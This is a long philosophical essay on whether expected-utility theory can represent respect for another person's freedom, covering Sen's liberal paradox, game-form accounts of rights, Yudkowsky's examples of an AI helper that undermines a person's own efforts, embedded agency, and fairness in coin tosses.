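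Dan would have preferred to wear blue next to Carla's white. That outcome differs from the actual one only in the colour of his shirt. If his right made him decisive over these two outcomes, the result would violate it. But Dan picked his shirt himself and nobody interfered, so it is hard to see how anyone violated his right to choose it.

The example doesn't depend on Dan being so cautious. Suppose he maximises expected utility, his outcomes have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, and he thinks Carla will wear white with probability p. Wearing white has expected utility p · 1 + (1 − p) · 2 = 2 − p, and wearing blue has expected utility p · 3 + (1 − p) · 0 = 3p. He therefore wears white whenever p is less than 1/2. If Carla also wears white, he gets his third choice because he guessed wrong, when wearing blue would have given him his first.

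Dan's freedom gives him control over sets of outcomes. If he wears white, Carla's choice determines which of the two outcomes with him in white occurs. To choose between two particular outcomes, he would need to know what Carla was wearing. If she owned only a white shirt and he knew it, he could bring about whichever of the two remaining outcomes he preferred.

Pattanaik and Xu use this to explain where Sen's account goes wrong. They call someone locally decisive over two outcomes if she gets the one she prefers when no others are available. Sen's condition is global, because it excludes the outcome she likes less from every set that also contains the one she prefers. The local condition implies the global one only if we assume that when society rejects y in a choice between x and y, it also rejects y from any larger set that includes x. It is reasonable to require this of a single planner,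 but Carla and Dan each choose their own clothes, and there is no reason to expect their separate choices to satisfy it.

The result can even change while their preferences stay the same. If each chooses the shirt that could lead to their favourite outcome, Carla wears white and Dan wears blue. So people's preferences and the available outcomes aren't enough to predict what happens when they choose freely, although a traditional social choice rule has no other inputs.

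The same preferences create a problem for Sen's account even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Carla and Dan are each decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt. Writing Carla's shirt first, her rights give white–white ≻ blue–white and blue–blue ≻ white–blue. Dan's give blue–white ≻ blue–blue and white–blue ≻ white–white, which completes a cycle. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out this kind of conflict in 1974. It does not arise for game forms, because two people can always wear whichever shirts they like, and nobody has to rank the results.

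### When someone violates a right

Game forms also have trouble representing rights that depend on the reason for an act. A worker's right to practise his religion prevents his employer from dismissing him because of his religion, but not from dismissing him for other reasons. The physical act is the same in either case, so a list of permitted acts can't express the right.

Pattanaik and Xu suggest looking at whole strategies. Suppose the worker can be a Hindu or a Muslim, and his employer decides whether to dismiss him once she knows which. She has four strategies: dismiss him either way, keep him either way, dismiss him only if he is a Hindu, or dismiss him only if he is a Muslim. His right permits the first two and forbids the others. Pattanaik and Xu admit that this takes her motive into account indirectly, since we infer it from what she would have done if he had chosen differently.

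The same method works for Ann, who might pay for both courses, neither, medicine only, or music only. Someone who thinks that Ben has no claim on her money, but that she shouldn't use it to control his career, would permit the first two strategies and forbid the others.

Pattanaik and Xu also doubt that playing a forbidden strategy always violates someone's right. They imagine an orthodox society that has just given women the right to go out unescorted. A woman's husband intends to punish her if she goes out alone, and she stays at home. Staying in is worth 100 to her, and going out and being punished is worth 10. In one version, going out without punishment is worth only 40, so she would have stayed in anyway. In another, it is worth 120, and she stays in only because she is afraid of him.

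They think the husband violates the woman's right only in the second version, because only there would she have acted differently if he had been unable to punish her. In the first version, he could violate it only if her preferences changed. By this test, Ann does not violate Ben's right if she would have refused to pay for music but he chooses medicine for his own reasons. Pettit would still count Ben as unfree. Whichever view is correct, the test depends on more than visible behavior, since in both versions the woman stays in and her husband does nothing.

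### Sen's answer

Sen answered the game-form theorists by using full histories as outcomes. A society that values letting people choose their own clothes can then rank "both wearing white by choice" above "both wearing white on someone's orders".

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) distinguished two aspects of liberty. The opportunity aspect is that liberty helps us get what we would choose in our private lives. The process aspect is that it leaves us in charge of those choices, whatever we end up with. He conceded that social choice theory had mostly dealt with the opportunity aspect, and that Sugden, as well as Gaertner and colleagues, were right to call this insufficient. But he thought the theory could also accommodate the process aspect by describing outcomes differently and valuing due process. He thought caring only about process was just as narrow.

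Sen added that attending to process does not resolve the liberal paradox. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. Prude would rather not read his, whatever Lewd does, and Lewd would rather read his, whatever Prude does. So only Lewd reads. If their other preferences are the same as before, both would prefer that only Prude read. There is no cycle, because there is no social ranking, but leaving them free still produces a result they both like less than another. Sen thought the solution was to let the claims of liberty and of unanimous preference qualify each other, taking into account the trade-offs that people themselves endorse.

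In a separate 1992 reply, he also pressed Gaertner and colleagues on how a society should decide which strategies to permit. This question is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to keep outcomes out of the theory of rights. It would be hard, for example, to decide whether people may smoke in a shared office without considering whether their colleagues will breathe the smoke.

Pattanaik and Xu, however, caution against drawing the distinction between the two approaches too sharply, and note that Gärdenfors had already expressed much the same idea as Nozick's in terms of outcomes. They also accept that people value being able to choose their actions because they hope to influence what happens. Someone whose many possible actions all lead to the same result has little freedom. They even consider treating "dismissing him because of his religion" as a different act from "dismissing him because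 he is lazy". This is Sen's method of adding detail to the description, applied to acts instead of outcomes.

The two sides therefore came to agree that process matters and that a formal theory can represent it. They did not settle whether other considerations can outweigh a right. A ranking like Sen's allows this, at least in principle, while Nozick's constraints rule it out.

### From a society to a single agent

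The cycle in the book example arises because society's ranking has to follow Prude's preference on one pair of outcomes, Lewd's on another, and the preference they share on the third. Ann's utility function also ranks outcomes, but the VNM axioms do not require it to follow other people's preferences in this way. So the liberal paradox does not rule out a utility function that gives weight to Ben's freedom.

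An agent could still face the problem if she adopted Sen's conditions as rules for her own preferences. Suppose a librarian with one copy of the book decides to prefer whatever Prude wants when only his reading is at issue, whatever Lewd wants when only his is, and whatever they both want when they agree. She will prefer P to L, L to N, and N to P. No utility function over these three outcomes can represent her preferences, and someone could use them as a money pump. But the problem comes from this particular way of deferring to other people, and she could care about their freedom without it.

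Sen's condition also differs in kind from a utility function. Minimal liberty is a condition on how the social ranking depends on people's preferences, and Sen warned in his 1971 reply against confusing it with a ranking that stays the same whatever people want. A utility function is a single ranking. Suppose Ann ranks medicine above music because Ben prefers it, while her brother does so because he wants a doctor in the family. If the only outcomes are "medicine" and "music", the same utility function represents them both. To tell them apart, we have to ask what they would prefer if Ben wanted to study music, or use more detailed outcomes, such as "Ben studies medicine, as he wanted".

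Ann cannot use part of Nozick's reply. A society may not need to rank outcomes, because what happens can result from many people's separate choices. But an agent who satisfies the VNM axioms has to rank every lottery, including those in which she takes the decision away from Ben. Ann can still follow Nozick's order by first ruling out the acts that violate a constraint and then maximising expected utility over the rest. Her utility function then explains how she chooses among the permitted acts, but not why she rejected the others.

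Sen's remedy carries over, since Ann can also use full histories as her outcomes. Sher gives a working example for societies, a measure of freedom that has the form of an expected value. It can score an option higher when a person chooses it than when someone else imposes it on her. The measure trades the benefits of an arrangement against the restrictions it places on people, and it can favour an arrangement that everyone likes less. Freedom then enters the ranking as one consideration among others, which Nozick wanted to avoid.

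Neither Sen's proof nor the definition of a game form involves probabilities. But Ann needs a utility function that applies to risky choices, so she must decide how bad it is to take a 1% risk of overriding Ben's choice. Cote argues that anyone who gives rights absolute priority cannot answer such questions coherently.

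## The argument that respect for freedom attaches to procedures

Before Ann can decide how much weight Ben's freedom should have, she needs to know whether a utility function can give it any weight. Leaving the choice to Ben and drawing from the urn both give a 0.9 probability of medicine and a 0.1 probability of music. Expected utility depends only on the outcomes and their probabilities, so it seems that no utility function could lead her to prefer one act to the other.

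### The four steps

In general terms, the argument goes like this.

1. Two procedures can give the same probability distribution over outcomes even though only one of them leaves the choice to the other person.
2. Someone who respects that person's freedom is not indifferent between the two procedures.
3. An agent with a VNM utility function must be indifferent between them.
4. So no VNM utility function can represent respect for another person's freedom.

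This argument is a reconstruction, because its premises come from different writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, comes closest to stating the first two in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He imagines an AI that could use different algorithms to reach the same decision about how to help someone. Some of these algorithms leave that person less control over his future, and Yudkowsky defends caring about which one the AI uses. Benya Fallenstein, who writes about decision theory, stated the third premise, the equal-distribution assumption, in 2012. Fallenstein accepted the assumption but stressed that it is a strong one.

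To apply the argument to Ann, let d be the utility she assigns to Ben becoming a doctor, and m the utility she assigns to his becoming a musician. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probabilities in an act's expected utility are those of each outcome on the supposition that the agent chooses that act. So

EU(leave the choice to Ben) = 0.9d + 0.1m = EU(draw from the urn).

The two are equal whatever numbers we choose for d and m.

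The problem does not depend on the urn. Imposing medicine has utility d, so Ann prefers leaving the choice to Ben only if 0.9d + 0.1m > d, which means m > d. But then she would do better by imposing music, which has utility m. If Ann's outcomes are just the two careers, the expected utility of leaving the choice to Ben lies between d and m, so she never has a reason to prefer it to the better of the two impositions.

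### Ann's procedure or Ben's

"Respect for Ben's freedom" could refer to two values. Ann might care about her own decision procedure and want it not to start from the career she would like Ben to have. Or she might care about Ben's procedure and want his deliberation to settle what he studies.

Ann can satisfy either value without the other. Suppose she writes to Ben's college saying she will pay only for medicine, but the letter gets lost and the college bills her for whatever he picks. Ben's deliberation settles his career, although Ann tried to prevent that. Now suppose she sincerely leaves the choice to him, but her brother secretly persuades every music college to reject him. Ann decided respectfully, but Ben had no real choice.

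People who think of respect as a constraint often mean that it constrains the agent's own decision procedure. A commenter on *Alignment and Freedom* describes freedoms as boundary conditions within which an agent may maximise something else. Ann would follow such a procedure if she accepted Nozick's side constraints. Arbital's *Preference framework*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses "decision algorithm" as a general term for these procedures, because an agent with a decision algorithm need not choose by preferring outcomes.

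If respect concerns Ann's own procedure, it is less clear that the third premise applies. Suppose she is certain that Ben will pick medicine. She might pay for his course because she has resolved to fund whatever he picks, or because she wants a doctor in the family and sees no need to interfere. She writes the same cheque in either case. If she can choose between these ways of deciding, we can treat them as two acts and ask how she ranks them. But if she decides in one of these ways without having chosen to, she has no lotteries to rank. Her utility function then leaves out something important about her, but she doesn't violate the axioms.

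### When an act interferes

We can define the value that concerns Ben's procedure more precisely. Let a be Ann's act, b the course Ben decides on, and f(a, b) the result. Ann's act interferes with Ben's choice when the result is the same for every b, but would have varied with b if she had acted in some other way open to her. We need the second condition because Ben's choice may be ineffective for reasons that have nothing to do with Ann. For example, if every music college has closed, he will not study music whatever she does.

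| Ann's act a | Result if Ben decides on medicine | Result if Ben decides on music | Does the act interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice to Ben | Medicine | Music | No |
| Draw from the urn | Medicine 0.9, music 0.1 | Medicine 0.9, music 0.1 | Yes |
| Impose medicine | Medicine | Medicine | Yes |

The function f is a game form for two players. The definition requires only that Ben's decision can affect the result, whereas the game-form account of rights needs a list of permitted strategies.

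The overall probabilities of the two careers do not show this. Ben has a 0.18 chance of ending up in the career he decided against if Ann draws from the urn, and no chance if she leaves the choice to him. But the overall chance of medicine is 0.9 either way, because the urn is as likely to wrongly assign him to music as to medicine.

The definition covers only complete interference. If Ann will pay for medicine or dentistry but not music, Ben's decision still makes some difference, so she does not count as interfering even though she has ruled out the option he may care about most.

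It also matters whether *a* stands for a particular act or for the rule behind it. In Yudkowsky's main example in *Free to Optimize*, an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest. If we consider only this act, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. But under the AI's rule, your efforts made no difference, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted this and given you the full million.

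Let b be the amount you earn. If a is the act of giving you $250, your total is b + 250, and each dollar you earn raises it by a dollar. If a is the rule of making up any shortfall below $1,000,000, and the AI predicts perfectly, your total is $1,000,000 for every b up to that amount. The defender of the rule-based view compares this case to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. People who "one-box" in that problem reason that if they had chosen differently, the forecast would have been different too.

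Yudkowsky then considers an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, so that you end up with $1,999,750. This AI helps you 4,000 times as much but interferes less, because your total is b + 1,000,000 whether we hold fixed the gift or the rule that determines it. If the AI gave you the same million because it wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750, your work would again be pointless.

A commenter on the essay suggests that what matters is not the AI's algorithm but what it would have done if you had worked more or less. This shifts the value from the helper's procedure to the effectiveness of yours. Another commenter adds that the difference in results should be commensurate with the difference in your actions. One way to measure this is the ratio

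(f(a, b′) − f(a, b)) / (b′ − b),

where b and b′ are two amounts you might earn. The ratio is 1 for the flat gift and 0 for the rule that makes up the whole shortfall. If the AI made up only half of any shortfall, it would be 1/2. This allows for degrees of interference, though it only works when both the choices and the results are numbers. Ben's careers are not.

Always treating a as the rule would give the wrong answer when Ann predicts Ben perfectly and enrols him without asking. His career depends on b if a is her rule. But once she has enrolled him in medicine, he stays there even if he announces the next day that he has decided on music. We can get the intuitive answer in both cases by requiring the result to depend on the other person's choice both when we hold the act fixed and when we hold the rule fixed. The AI's top-up fails this test when we hold its rule fixed, and Ann's enrolment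 fails when we hold her act fixed. Letting Ben choose passes both parts of the test.

Yudkowsky proposes that the helper improve the rules people live under and then stop intervening. He compares this to courts that follow precedent, which lets people plan around the law. The rules would have to be predictable, but that is not enough. A public guarantee to top up everyone's income to $1,000,000 would be predictable, yet earnings below that amount would make no difference to a person's final income. Ann would do better to set up a trust that pays for any course, because the trust would not adjust to offset Ben's decision.

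### Valuing freedom or something close to it

If Ann lets Ben choose only so that he gets a career he wants, as in Kreps's model, the urn and Ben's choice give different distributions over the outcomes that matter to her, and the case is no longer an example of the first premise. Estrup begins *Some Remarks on the Concepts of Preferences and Freedom of Choice* with a similar doubt. He grants that most people will regard freedom of choice as a value in itself, but questions whether they are right.

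A participant in the discussion of *Alignment and Freedom* recommends a good test, which is to change someone's options without changing which of them is best. The participant objects to examples such as bulldozing a car-free neighbourhood, which is bad mainly because people prefer neighbourhoods to rubble. In Ann's case, we can suppose she is certain that Ben will decide on medicine. Whether she leaves the choice to him or imposes medicine, he becomes a doctor and wants to be one. If she still prefers to leave the choice to him, her preference is not about his career or how well it suits him.

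This pair of acts suits the argument better than Ben's choice and the urn, because these two acts don't differ instrumentally. Many people seem to have the preference, as the case of the loyal citizen suggested. The experiments on decision rights found a similar preference when the choices were people's own.

A sceptic could reply that we are almost never certain what someone else will choose. People may have learned to let others decide because their own predictions are often wrong, and may still feel that this matters in an imaginary case where it has no practical benefit. That would explain the preference without showing that it is mistaken, and people might well keep it after accepting the explanation.

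Alternatively, people may value only the feeling of being free. The discussion of the LessWrong post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* includes a similar dispute about money. One participant would rather earn $100 than be given it, and would rather be given it than steal it. He says he would still object to stealing it if the victim thought she had mislaid it and, while looking for it, found another $100 that she would otherwise never have discovered.

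A critic replies that such preferences are about the present, including what people remember doing. Everything we know about the past comes from present evidence, so someone who cares about the past will act just like someone who cares only about suitable features of the present and future. The first participant answers that this shows only that he can be fooled. If someone tricks him into thinking he earned the money, he hasn't got what he wanted. Yudkowsky likewise insists that he wants to steer his own life, not just believe that he does.

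The critic's argument is weaker when the freedom belongs to someone else. Suppose Ann could draw a ball from the urn and then convince Ben that the result had been his own idea. If she cared only about his feeling of freedom, this would be as good as letting him choose, but if she respects his freedom, she will refuse. She knows she would be deceiving him, so the two motives lead to different acts even though Ben would never find out.

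### Whether Ann has to be indifferent

The third premise follows from the formula for expected utility. One way to soften it is to interpret the axioms as conditions on strong preferences only, as the pseudonymous writer Academian suggests in *VNM expected utility theory*. A preference is strong if the agent would give up some chance of an important outcome to satisfy it. A parent can then prefer tossing a coin for the car to picking a child herself, and still count as indifferent in the VNM sense. But she can't prefer the toss if it carries a 2% risk of neither child getting the car.

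Ann could use Ben's freedom as a tie-breaker in the same way, and let him choose instead of drawing from the urn. But if she even slightly prefers to have a doctor in the family, imposing medicine has an expected utility 0.1(d − m) higher than leaving the choice to him, so there is no tie. She would then override him for the smallest improvement in the odds, so she would hardly be respecting his freedom.

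One can also resist the premise by asking what Ann would lose by violating it. Suppose she is about to draw from the urn and would pay £10 to let Ben choose instead. After paying, she has no wish to go back to the urn, so nobody can take more money from her by offering to reverse the trade. Her preferences, unlike the stamp collector's, are not circular. She has spent £10 without changing the odds of either career, but that is a waste only if the careers are all she cares about.

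People discussing *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* disagree about what follows from cases like this. The post argues that applying the VNM theorem to real minds assumes that they care only about the external world and not about how they make decisions. In a reply, Habryka says the axioms are compatible with preferences about the process. Another commenter says an agent is VNM-rational roughly if no one can exploit it with a series of bets, and adds that an agent can care about how its own mind runs without being exploitable.

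Steven Byrnes, writing in the same discussion, says that arguments from exploitation show only that someone whose preferences are exclusively about the distant future should satisfy the axioms when we define outcomes as future states of the world. Someone with other preferences can admit that she would lose out by that measure and carry on as before. So Ann has no reason to become indifferent just because the careers are equally likely. If her preferences are otherwise consistent, it is more natural to suspect that the list of outcomes should have included more than the two careers.

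### What has to be left out of an outcome

The first premise is true if outcomes are end results. If outcomes are full histories, Ben's choice and the urn don't have the same distribution over outcomes, so the third premise, though still true, doesn't apply to them.

So the argument shows only that a utility function over end results cannot represent respect for freedom. Its stated conclusion covers every VNM utility function, and to support that it needs a reason why outcomes can't include procedures. One commenter on *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* asserts that the VNM framework does exclude them, and that an outcome also can't include an agent's beliefs or histories that might have happened but didn't. Another participant finds this too restrictive. He assumes that he may count his loved ones' states of mind as part of an outcome, and can't see why he should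 treat his own differently.

A ban on including the agent's own procedure would affect only one of the two kinds of respect. If Ann cares about how she herself decides, the ban would exclude what she values. If she cares about whether Ben's deliberation settles his career, she may include his deliberation just as she may include his health, since Ben is not the agent whose utility function is in question.

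However, the further ban on histories that didn't happen would affect Ann, because whether she interferes depends on f(a, b) for every b, including the decisions Ben doesn't make. Suppose again that she is certain he will decide on medicine. Ben decides on medicine, Ann pays, and he becomes a doctor, whether her policy is to pay for either course or only for medicine. The two policies give the same distribution over everything that Ben and Ann outwardly do, but only the first leaves him a choice. So we can repeat the argument even after adding Ben's decision and Ann's payment to the outcomes.

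### Options that nobody takes

Choice theorists call a closely related problem menu-dependence, which means preferring A to B when one set of options is available and B to A when another is. In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest choosing from a basket of fruit takes an apple if there are two, but takes nothing if there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last one.

No utility function over "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, because the first requires u(nothing) > u(apple) and the second requires u(apple) > u(nothing). Yet the guest does not seem confused, and it is easy to explain why she cares about the second apple even though she doesn't eat it.

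One explanation fits the definition of interference, with b as the next guest's decision about whether to have an apple. If the first guest takes the only apple, the next guest gets none whatever she decides. If the first guest takes one of two apples, the next guest can still have one if she wants. So taking an apple interferes with the next guest's choice in the first case but not in the second.

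Fallenstein gives a less tidy example. Alice, a manager, has decided to give Bob the same large bonus as last year. The head of another division then asks whether she can recommend anyone for a new project. Bob would love the work and is ideal for it, but Alice needs him on his current contract, so she decides not to recommend him. She feels bad and gives him a larger bonus to make up for it. On reflection, she still thinks the larger bonus is right, simply because she could have recommended him and didn't.

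Before the message, Alice could choose between the usual bonus and a larger one, and she preferred the usual bonus. Afterwards she had a third option, which she rejected, but she now preferred the larger bonus to the usual one.

Perhaps the message taught Alice something about Bob, for example that he is more valuable to the company than she had realised. In that case her preference need not depend on the menu, because anyone may change her mind when she learns something new. Sen also has an example of this, in which someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals what kind of person the acquaintance is. To isolate the menu's effect on Alice, we would have to suppose that she already knew how well Bob would suit such a project, and learned only that she could recommend him.

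Even then, Alice's preference differs from respect for Bob's freedom, because it depends on what she could have done rather than on what he could have done. Ann can prefer leaving the choice to Ben over drawing from the urn, and the urn over imposing medicine, whatever other options she has, so her ranking of these acts is not menu-dependent. She cares about Ben's menu, and values his choosing medicine more when he could have chosen music.

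Fallenstein doubted that preferences like Alice's would survive reflection, but warned that it can be dangerous to ban kinds of preference as irrational by adopting a decision theory that excludes them. A similar intuition suggests that nobody should care what planning algorithm an AI uses as long as it works. Such a ban would also apply to someone who minds whether the AI has "planned out your whole life in advance, in detail", and Fallenstein was far from certain that this person is making a mistake. Interpreted strictly, the ban might even exclude the wish that an AI not run conscious simulations of people while planning.

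A person might object to having an AI plan her life for at least two reasons. One is that the AI might steer her back to the life it has planned, whatever she decides. The other is the computation itself, which she might mind even if the AI, like Ann with her sealed envelope, only predicted her life and never acted on the prediction.

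## The reply that procedures are part of the world

The main reply to the argument that no utility function can represent respect for freedom begins with the observation that procedures are part of the world. An AI that plans a person's life does so on particular machines over a particular period, and Ann thinks about Ben's career with her brain.

1. Agents are physical, so whenever an agent runs a decision procedure, an event takes place in the world.
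2. A full history includes every event, so it includes the running of decision procedures.
3. An agent may define her utility function on full histories.
4. So her utility function may rate one history above another because of the procedures in it.

The reply keeps the equal-distribution assumption. Ann must still rank two acts equally if each outcome is as likely under one as under the other, but she decides what the outcomes include.

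### Agents inside the world

Many theories of rational choice ignore the fact that agents are physical. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain what these theories leave out by comparing two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. Her choice of action is "just another fact about the environment".

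Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent, including the computation by which it decides, is part of the physical world it acts on. All real agents are embedded, but the best-known theoretical model of an agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is not. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so it never appears in any of those environments.

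A ban on counting an agent's own procedure as part of the outcome makes sense for Alexei, since his thinking happens outside the game. The commenter who thought the VNM framework includes such a ban accepted the comparison and described VNM-rational agents as Cartesian dualists, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. But the four axioms set no condition on where the agent is, so Emmy can satisfy them too, even though her thinking is part of her world.

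Ann needs this point only if she cares about how she herself decides. Even an agent as detached as Alexei could care about how someone else, such as a character in his game, decides.

Embedding also makes trouble for expected utility theory. To work out the expected utility of an act, an agent has to suppose that she performs it, and this is hard to make sense of if she already knows that she won't. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent who can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. The probability of any result R, given that she takes the five, is

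P(R and she takes the five) / P(she takes the five) = 0/0,

which is undefined.

An agent that uses logic instead of probabilities can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that takes the five if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the program found a proof of P, it would take the five. P would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The logician Martin Löb proved that whenever we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement. So if the program searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the five.

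Ann faces a similar difficulty when she compares her own way of deciding with one she is certain she won't use. People manage such comparisons all the time, but Demski and Garrabrant think nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how they do it. This gap is in the theory of choice in general and would remain even if Ann cared only about which career Ben ended up in, so it gives her no reason to leave procedures out of her outcomes.

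### What to include in an outcome

Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she can't store a detailed model of all of it. Ann can't either, so she can't assign utilities by going through full histories one at a time. Fallenstein's definition of an outcome makes the task more manageable. An outcome includes all the information, and only the information, in a complete description of the world's past, present and future that matters to what the agent values for its own sake. Most people don't care how the atoms in the sun are arranged, so for them two histories that differ only in that arrangement have the same outcome.

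Like Joyce's test, this definition makes the equal-distribution assumption much easier to accept, because outcomes include everything about an act that matters to the agent. Fallenstein applies it to an AI's choice between two courses of action. The AI's owner may care which one it carries out, but then the two lead to different outcomes, because carrying out a course of action is itself something that happens in the world.

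Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, argues that Ann's utility function can depend on things outside her own mind. One objection is that she makes her decisions with her mind and has no other access to the world, so perhaps she can rate only her own future experiences. De Blanc replies that this confuses the mind that does the calculating with the minds in the futures it imagines. When Ann compares two plans, she does all her thinking in her head now, but she can rate the futures she imagines by any of their features, such as how many people have ice cream. De Blanc points out that her preferences over lotteries will satisfy the VNM axioms whichever features she uses.

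A commenter on de Blanc's essay imagines two pills. One cures your dying friend but leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that he died. The other lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well, with occasional hallucinations of pleasant conversations with him. Presumably you would choose the first, although the second would give you better experiences. Ann could draw from the urn and then convince Ben that the result was his own idea. Her refusal to do so is the same kind of preference.

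### Utilities for Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann cares about which career Ben will have and whether his own choice settled it. The second fact may not be part of a physical history, because it seems to depend partly on what would have happened if he had chosen differently. If we assume for now that it is, Ann has four outcomes to rate. She rates medicine at 10 and music at 4, and adds 3 if Ben's own choice settled his career.

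| Ben's career | His own choice settled it | Something else settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 13 | 10 |
| Music | 7 | 4 |

As before, she believes that Ben would choose medicine with probability 0.9. The expected utilities of her three acts are

EU(leave the choice to Ben) = 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 7 = 12.4,

EU(impose medicine) = 10,

EU(draw from the urn) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

So Ann prefers leaving the choice to Ben over imposing medicine, and imposing medicine over the urn. Ben's choice and the urn still give the same probabilities of medicine and music, but Ann's expected utility is now 3 higher when Ben chooses.

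Her preferences satisfy every axiom of the VNM theorem. We can check this directly because we already have a utility function for them, so we don't need the hard part of the theorem, which derives such a function from the axioms.

- Completeness and transitivity hold because every lottery over the four outcomes has a single number as its expected utility, and Ann prefers whichever lottery has the higher number.
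- Independence holds because expected utility averages across a mixture. Suppose Ann has a chance p of leaving the choice to Ben, and otherwise gets some lottery C. If we replace Ben's choice with the urn, the expected utility falls by p × (12.4 − 9.4) = 3p, whatever C is. So she prefers the mixture with Ben's choice for any p above zero.
- Continuity holds because the value of a mixture changes smoothly with the odds. A chance p of leaving the choice to Ben, and otherwise the urn, is worth 9.4 + 3p. This is better than imposing medicine if p is more than 0.2, and worse if p is less.

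Only ratios between differences in utility have meaning, so the 3 matters only as half the difference between medicine and music. This ratio determines how much risk Ann will accept for the sake of Ben's freedom. If he would choose medicine with probability q, leaving the choice to him is worth 13q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + 6q, which is more than 10 only if q is more than 1/2. So she would let him choose only if she thought he would probably pick medicine.

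These utilities also give Ann a reason to break her word. Suppose she has told Ben that he can choose, he chooses music, and she hasn't paid yet. Paying for music is worth 7 to her, and insisting on medicine is worth 10. If she would insist on medicine at this point, she was never leaving the choice to him, and she loses the extra 3 even if he picks medicine. Leaving the choice to Ben is therefore worth 12.4 only if she can commit herself in advance, for instance by setting up a trust. If she added more than 6 for his own choice instead of 3, she would have no reason to break her word, because a musical career he had chosen would be worth more to her than a medical career he hadn't.

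### Coin tosses

Economists had debated a very similar case long before anyone applied the reply to freedom. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used such a case to criticise John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which relies on the axioms of expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the problem with a hospital that has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally, and have waited equally long. Giving the kidney to one would be no better than giving it to the other, but many people think the hospital should hold a fair lottery instead of just picking someone.

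| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 2 gets the kidney |
| Pick patient 1 | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 1 gets the kidney |

The two policies have the same result if the coin lands heads, and different but equally good results if it lands tails. By a principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance, two policies are equally good if their results are equally good however things turn out. So tossing the coin can't be better than picking patient 1. But Diamond thought it was, because it gives both patients what he called a "fair shake".

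In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing between them.

The mother's preference for tossing a coin seems to violate independence, like the parent's preference for tossing one to give away the car. Let D be the outcome in which her daughter gets the treat and S the outcome in which her son does. She ranks D and S equally but prefers the toss, which is an even mixture of them.

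According to Bradley and Stefánsson, John Broome and others reply that if the lottery is better because it is fair, its fairness belongs in the description of its outcomes. We already distinguish getting something honestly from getting it dishonestly. As with the car, the new outcomes are "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "my son gets the treat after a fair toss". If the mother gives D and S a utility of 10 and each new outcome a utility of 11, the toss is worth 11 and picking a child is worth 10. The argument from independence fails because the toss is no longer a mixture of D and S.

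Redescribing the outcomes also explains why the mother stops after one toss. Suppose her daughter wins, and her son points out that their mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. If the outcomes were only D and S, she would have to agree and toss again, and the same would be true after every toss. With the more detailed outcomes, handing over the treat and tossing again both have a utility of 11, because the son has already had his chance, so she has no reason to toss again.

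Fallenstein's version of the car example replaces the race for the keys with a crazy old kindergarten teacher. The parent could ask the teacher which child behaved better, and thinks the teacher is equally likely to name either. Fallenstein argues that critics of independence who deny that the parent must be indifferent between the toss and asking the teacher should have objected earlier, to the equal-distribution assumption.

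This is a good reason to think that independence was not the problem. Preferring the toss to the teacher is like preferring Ben's choice to the urn. The parent has to care about something that "D" and "S" leave out. Giving up independence would not be enough to allow this preference, but adding the missing feature to the outcomes makes the preference consistent with all the axioms.

### How to redescribe the toss

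It is less clear what to add. Fallenstein rejects "each child had a 50% chance" because that is not a property of the world, so the parent can't steer the world towards it. The fact that the parent assigned each child a probability of 50% is a property of the world. But she assigned the same probabilities when she considered asking the teacher, so this can't be what makes the toss better.

Bradley and Stefánsson are more willing to treat chances as things people can value. In the theory they favour, an agent's preferences cover descriptions of chances as well as of what happens, so a planner can value equality of chances between the patients for its own sake. They think Broome's reply contains "a core of truth" but does not settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether any redescription avoids contradictions.

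The VNM theorem can require an agent to rank impossible scenarios. It applies to an agent with preferences over every lottery on her outcomes, including the lottery that gives "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" a probability of 1. Nothing the mother could do before the toss would make that outcome certain, because a toss that her daughter is sure to win is not fair. A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* objects that standard theories force agents to rank such scenarios, and recommends the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which requires preferences only over scenarios that the agent considers possible. That theory also treats acts, states of the world and consequences as objects of the same type, so an agent can include herself in the world she is reasoning about.

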